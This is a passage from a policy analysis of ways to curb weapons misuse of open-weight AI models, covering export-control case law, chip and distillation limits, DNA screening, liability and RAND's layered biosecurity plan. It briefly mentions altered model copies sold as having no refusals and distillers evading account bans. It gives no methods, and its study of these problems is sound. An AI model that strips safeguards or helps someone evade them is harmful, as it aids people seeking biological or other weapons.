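In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two to one, to suspend the ban while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if the group posted the files and later lost, the files would stay online, so the harm to national security would be permanent. It declined to say whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked it. His later ruling rested on administrative law, including the department's failure to explain why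 it had changed its position, and he did not decide the speech question either.

In 2020 the government transferred most of these controls to Commerce, which made an exception to its exclusion for published information. Under the exception, a gun file remains subject to export controls even after somebody posts it, if the file is ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or a firearm's frame or receiver. The government then argued that the group's case against the State Department was moot because the department no longer regulated the files (W.D. Tex.'s *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)).

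The exception for gun files shows that a published file can still be subject to American export law. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for model weights. But the gun-file rule lets the government punish people who post the files, and does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

### How far do weights resemble code or gun files?

The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers write it partly for other people to read. Model weights are produced by training, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. That makes them closer to object code, whose protection the *Bernstein* panel left undecided. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and developers publish them partly for that purpose.

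Even if weights are speech, the government might still be able to regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. The government could defend a control on weights in the same way, by showing that a model gives substantial help with making a pathogen.

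People can use model weights, like gun files, without understanding what is inside them. But a file for a pistol frame has one main purpose, while a model can answer millions of questions, most of them harmless, and can't make any object by itself. An exception modeled on the gun rule would therefore need to identify dangerous models by test results, and testing for dangerous abilities is harder with guidance software than with pathogens. A limit based on the amount of computation used in training would catch many models with no special ability in weapons design.

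The procedure for restricting publication may matter as much as what is restricted. The *Bernstein* panel's objections about discretion, deadlines and court supervision would apply to a secret letter ordering a developer not to publish. A law with written thresholds, a time limit and a right of appeal would be easier to defend. Anthropic asked for something similar in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process.

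### Where export controls might still work

Joe Khawam, a lawyer who writes about export controls and AI, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. His general point is sound, because a weapon maker needs more than the weights, and some of what they need still passes through companies that the law can reach.

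Export controls on the weights themselves are useful only before publication. A licensing system could require closed developers to secure their weights and could stop them from giving copies to a foreign weapons programme. Spies would bypass the licensing process, so only the security requirements would affect theft.

After a model's weights are published, export law can still restrict services that people provide around the model. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department can tell companies they need a licence for any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. An American firm that fine-tuned a free model for a foreign biological weapons programme might need a licence for that work, even though the model itself does not require one. This would help against states and organised groups that hire specialists or rent computers. Controls on chips and laboratory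 equipment similarly restrict physical goods.

Export controls on open models do nothing about people inside the United States who want to misuse a model, as another Just Security article points out. The article adds that developers would have to identify everyone who received the weights, which would end open access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more generally that policymakers should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. It calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

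Export controls can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights applies to an AI company's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so it could lock out some of the researchers who would repair a dangerous model. Lutnick's first letter covered those employees at Anthropic, and he didn't exempt them for Mythos 5 until two weeks later.

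## Which other control points could limit the danger?

Once capable weights are public, the most durable remaining controls are physical, because a weapon maker has to obtain materials whichever model they use. These controls work best for biological weapons, since laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, and worst for small drones, whose parts are ordinary electronics. Controls on training chips and data can delay the next open-weight model but can't affect models already downloaded.

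### Limits on advanced chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips. American companies design most of them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without these chips. He added that holding back developers outside the reach of US law would indirectly reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic would also gain commercially from holding back these developers, because it competes with them.

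Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them instead. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

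The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The rule also covers chips a data centre already owns if it later starts renting them to such customers. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, whose legal status had been unresolved since 2025.

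The new rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies its rules did not cover selling computing power. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Smuggling is also a problem. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

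After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models, though they might have caught up without the controls. The controls cost American chip companies sales and burden ordinary buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the November rule introduced new licence requirements. They do almost nothing to stop people from using a published model, since eight processors are enough to run Kimi K3.

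### Measures against distillation

Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so Amodei thinks Chinese developers can use it to get partly around the chip limits. In April 2026 the White House science office warned that organisations based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In July the office's director said that Moonshot AI may have operated a covert platform to distil American models, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

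Preventing distillation is mostly up to the closed companies, which can check customers' identities, limit new accounts and warn one another about fraud. They already ban accounts they catch. Governments could also sue or impose sanctions. A developer can respond by opening more accounts, going through resellers or buying training data openly. The House committee's later report raised concerns about American data-labelling companies that supply Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

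These measures also affect legitimate customers. Identity checks deter people who value their privacy, and hiding more of a model's reasoning from distillers makes its answers harder for everyone to check.

Lawmakers also worry that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports. This risk is a good reason to keep distillers away from models with dangerous abilities, especially the versions with looser safeguards that companies offer through trusted access.

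### Duties on sites that host weights

A government could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, as well as altered copies advertised as having no refusals. It could also require the sites to record who uploads each model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* includes distributors, along with developers and governments, among those whose mistakes could contribute to an attack.

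Removing a model from a hosting site would mostly stop casual users, since others could find a copy elsewhere. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but even slight fine-tuning changes the file. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) observes in the foreword to its November report that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that tracing these versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

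Hosting duties would hinder safety research, because many studies of tamper resistance depend on downloading models and altering them. A site could give vetted researchers access to removed models, but it would need staff to vet them. In the United States, a law ordering sites to delete weights might also violate the First Amendment, an argument that NTIA's *Policy Approaches* attributes to some commenters on its 2024 inquiry. For now, American sites mostly set their own rules.

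### Customer checks by cloud companies

People who can't afford the hardware for a large open-weight model have to rent processors or pay a company that runs the model. A company that runs the model could screen requests and review accounts, much as Anthropic does. One that only rents out processors knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it usually can't see what they ask the model.

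The November chip rule gives data centres a reason to check whether Chinese companies own their customers. It doesn't require them to ask what customers intend to do with a model, and it doesn't cover an American who rents eight processors. Governments could build on the records from these checks by requiring cloud companies to verify anyone who rents enough hardware to run a leading model. They could also require companies that host open-weight models to screen requests about pathogens, since hosts that screen voluntarily lose customers to those that don't.

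Checks like these would hinder a group like Boko Haram, which lacked the hardware to run a large model, but a richer group could buy its own hardware or rent it through a front company abroad. The protection will also weaken as small models improve. Screening would take away the privacy that draws many legitimate businesses to open-weight models, unless they bought their own machines.

### Liability

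Courts could make a developer pay if its model helped someone carry out an attack. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) discusses several ways to do this. Under a negligence rule, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping the kind of risk assessment that California requires. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had been careful. The Belfer Center compares this with the law on wild animals, whose owners are responsible for any harm because they chose to keep something nobody can fully control. The comparison suits open weights fairly well, since the developer knows before releasing them that it can't take them back.

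Victims would find it difficult to prove that a model helped an attacker, because someone who runs a model privately may leave no record of what it told them. The developer might be in China, and the person who removed the model's safeguards might be anonymous. Even a large company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability would therefore mainly influence American developers and hosts with money to lose, and it might make universities and small companies afraid to publish harmless models.

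The Belfer Center considers current liability law insufficient on its own because it takes effect only after someone has been harmed. It would use liability to back up safety requirements, and suggests protecting companies from lawsuits if they can show that they complied in good faith. The White House has moved towards less liability with its March 2026 proposal for federal legislation, which would shield AI companies from some third-party liability and included no safeguards against biological risks.

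### Bans on using Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recommended in a report that Chinese-developed models be barred from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report's 12 recommendations also include systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record).

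A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the chairmen want to extend the exclusion to other Chinese developers. They also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. Before the report came out, the coding-tool company Cursor, which built one of its models on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

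The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on Chinese technology and hidden flaws in software that Americans rely on. A ban could reduce both risks, but it would raise costs for the businesses and agencies that have to switch. It would do very little about weapons because, as Amodei objected in July, people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A rule for American contractors would not have stopped an attacker described in the report, who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

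The chairmen also propose an American open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. The initiative would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, but it would also add to the supply of capable open weights. Its effect on weapons risks would depend on whether the developers withheld models that failed safety tests.

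### Measures held in reserve

Governments could prepare restrictions now and use them only if the danger becomes clear. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) introduces uncensorable.ai, a policy framework based on this idea. The framework sorts US options for open-weight models into four levels. The first three would apply only if the government concluded that the models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests. The author focuses on biological weapons but thinks the same measures could address other misuse, and hopes that better safeguards will make most of these measures unnecessary.

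Waiting for evidence spares legitimate users a restriction that may be pointless. However, the tests could well show that a model is dangerous after people have already downloaded its weights. The reserved measures could then limit the services around that model and delay its successors, but they could not remove the downloaded copies. The plan therefore works best if officials use tests of closed models as an early warning.

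The Counterfactual also notes that China has the world's most sophisticated internet censorship system, yet Chinese companies are the leading distributors of models that people can use to get around it. That might eventually give Beijing its own reason to limit releases. The House committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

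A biologist can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. The company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is and refuse a suspicious order. This screening works equally well whether the customer planned the experiment with Claude, a private copy of Kimi K3 or a textbook, because none of them can supply the DNA.

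On 5 November 2026, the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements phase in over 340 days and will not apply fully until October 2027.

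Biosecurity experts quoted in the article welcomed the policy but described large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal funding and exempts very short sequences, and he worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that scientists have other ways to alter DNA, and that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to take back old machines. Drew Endy of Stanford University questioned whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to make the system work, would get enough money.

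Congress could extend screening to everyone else. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. The bill would require companies to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits, according to PolicyRisk's summary. It would also support ways for companies to detect split orders without sharing customer data with one another. Fines could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

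Screening costs legitimate companies relatively little. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading American biotechnology firms already follow the standards in the bill. Still, the Belfer Center expects screening to take up a growing share of suppliers' budgets as DNA becomes cheaper, and suggests tax refunds or subsidies. A national law has limited reach because customers can order from other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread further if screening were a condition for foreign suppliers to sell in the United States.

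Better AI models could also weaken the screening. Most suppliers compare orders with a list, which works for known pathogens but can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on it. The Belfer Center therefore wants suppliers to predict what a sequence does. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the federal standard was due to move in this direction on 13 October, but that the government had not issued its promised guidance as of 2 October. Predicting function is harder than matching a list, and it may delay more harmless orders.

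Laboratories are another place to check customers. Some companies let clients design experiments online and have robots or staff carry them out. The Belfer Center found no uniform or mandatory system for screening these clients. Inspectors can also miss laboratories entirely. The Counterfactual describes an illegal one that police and the FBI raided in Las Vegas in January 2026. Its operator had also run a laboratory in Reedley, California, where investigators found possible pathogens three years earlier. Officials had known since 2023 that the operation might have links to Las Vegas, but they found the second site only after a separate tip.

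### Controls on chemicals and explosives

Chemical weapons and bombs also need ingredients that a model can't supply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare certain chemicals that can be used to make them. International inspectors visit factories that handle these chemicals, and many governments require licences to export them. The European Union restricts sales to the public of several ingredients for homemade explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

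These rules are most useful against individuals and small groups, who have to buy what they need. But a buyer can try to look legitimate. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist described earlier, set up a farming business before he bought fertiliser for his bomb. The rules also can't cover every chemical useful for weapons, because farms, factories and households depend on many of them. A state can make its own ingredients or break the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, but the treaty's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out chemical attacks.

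Controls on chemicals can stay effective for a long time because better software doesn't remove the need for the ingredients. But a model might suggest a substitute that isn't on any control list, so regulators will have to update the lists as models improve.

### Controls on drone and missile parts

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 governments, restricts exports of missiles, large drones and many of their components. Its strictest rules cover systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These systems need powerful engines, strong lightweight materials and precise sensors, which relatively few companies make. Even if export controls don't stop a missile or drone programme, they can delay it and make it more expensive. They can also expose it, because each disguised purchase gives a supplier, bank or customs officer a chance to notice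 something odd.

Small drones use much more ordinary parts. A phone contains a camera, motion sensors, a satellite navigation receiver and a capable processor, and the guided rocket in northern Yemen had a phone-class flight computer. The House committee notes that American farmers, construction companies, surveyors and police departments came to rely on cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI. The federal government restricted new foreign-made models and components in December 2025 but left many drones in use. A rule strict enough to keep such parts from every weapon maker would also stop most of these users from buying a drone.

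Better guidance software weakens component controls further, because it can partly make up for cheap sensors. Controls on the explosive payload are therefore more promising than controls on the electronics. Governments already regulate military explosives closely, and limits on the ingredients for homemade explosives apply whether the bomb is in a van or on a drone. Explosives controls are less useful in a war zone, where armed groups can capture munitions or get them from a friendly state.

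### RAND's layered plan for biology

No single measure can stop every biological attack, so RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (Guerra et al., August 2026) proposes nine that could support one another. The plan is designed for attacks at least ten times the scale of Covid-19.

Three of the measures limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, such as through trusted access programmes and safeguards for open models. Another expands screening of biological weapon materials and the people who buy them. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, finding out who was responsible, and responding quickly to outbreaks.

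The access and materials measures are the most likely to stop a lone actor, who may have no other source of help or DNA. States can usually get around them. RAND expects states to be more likely to hold back if an attack looks costly, likely to fail or easy to trace to them, which makes early warning, attribution and outbreak response more important against them. Deterrence is less reliable against someone who expects to die or doesn't care about being caught. But a fast response limits the harm from any attack or natural outbreak, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

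An invented example shows why the type of attacker matters. Suppose four independent layers each stop a lone actor 40% of the time. The actor gets past all four in 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). If each layer stops a state only 5% of the time, the state gets through in 81% of attempts (0.95⁴). Real layers would overlap, so the protection would be lower. For example, a scientist's genuine university post might get them past both the trusted-access check and the check on a DNA order.

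Open weights undermine the parts of RAND's plan that depend on a company running the model. Nobody can monitor a private copy, and trusted access is easier to avoid if an open-weight model is nearly as good. The other measures remain available, though investigators would have fewer clues to combine. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that someone who tries several models, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers may look suspicious only when all these contacts are viewed together. If that person runs the models privately, the suppliers and sellers still have records. An earlier RAND publication, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, also prioritizes enforcing the existing protections on materials and equipment.

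The plan would be expensive, and RAND says some measures will take years to build and several will lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Sharing warning signs also means collecting data about many innocent scientists. Axios points out that restricting biological data and tools could slow medical research, so Guerra proposes tiered access, with only vetted scientists allowed to use the most dangerous datasets. RAND initiated the research, paid for it partly with philanthropic gifts, and says the donors had no influence over the findings (RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026)).

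### How the options compare

The table leaves out export controls on weights and mandatory testing, which earlier sections cover. Durability here means how well a measure would keep working as open-weight models spread and improve.

| Option | Status in December 2026 | Whom it mainly affects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits | In force | Developers in China and other embargoed countries | Delays future models only |
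| Measures against distillation | Mostly company practice | Developers who copy closed models | Low to moderate; new accounts can replace banned ones |
| Duties on hosting sites | Mostly voluntary in the US | Casual users | Low once copies spread |
| Cloud customer checks | Partial, aimed at Chinese companies | Groups that must rent hardware | Falls as small models improve |
| Liability | Possible but hard to prove | Companies with assets in reach of a court | Moderate for them, low for anonymous or foreign publishers |
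| Bans on use | DeepSeek only, in federal civilian systems | Agencies and law-abiding businesses | Very low against weapon makers |
| DNA screening | Phasing in for US-funded research | Lone actors and small groups | High if universal and updated for new designs |
| Chemical and explosives controls | In force in many countries | Lone actors and small groups | High |
| Drone and missile parts | In force, strictest for large systems | Missile programmes | Moderate for large missiles, low for small drones |
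| Attribution and outbreak response | Partial | States; response also limits harm from others | High |
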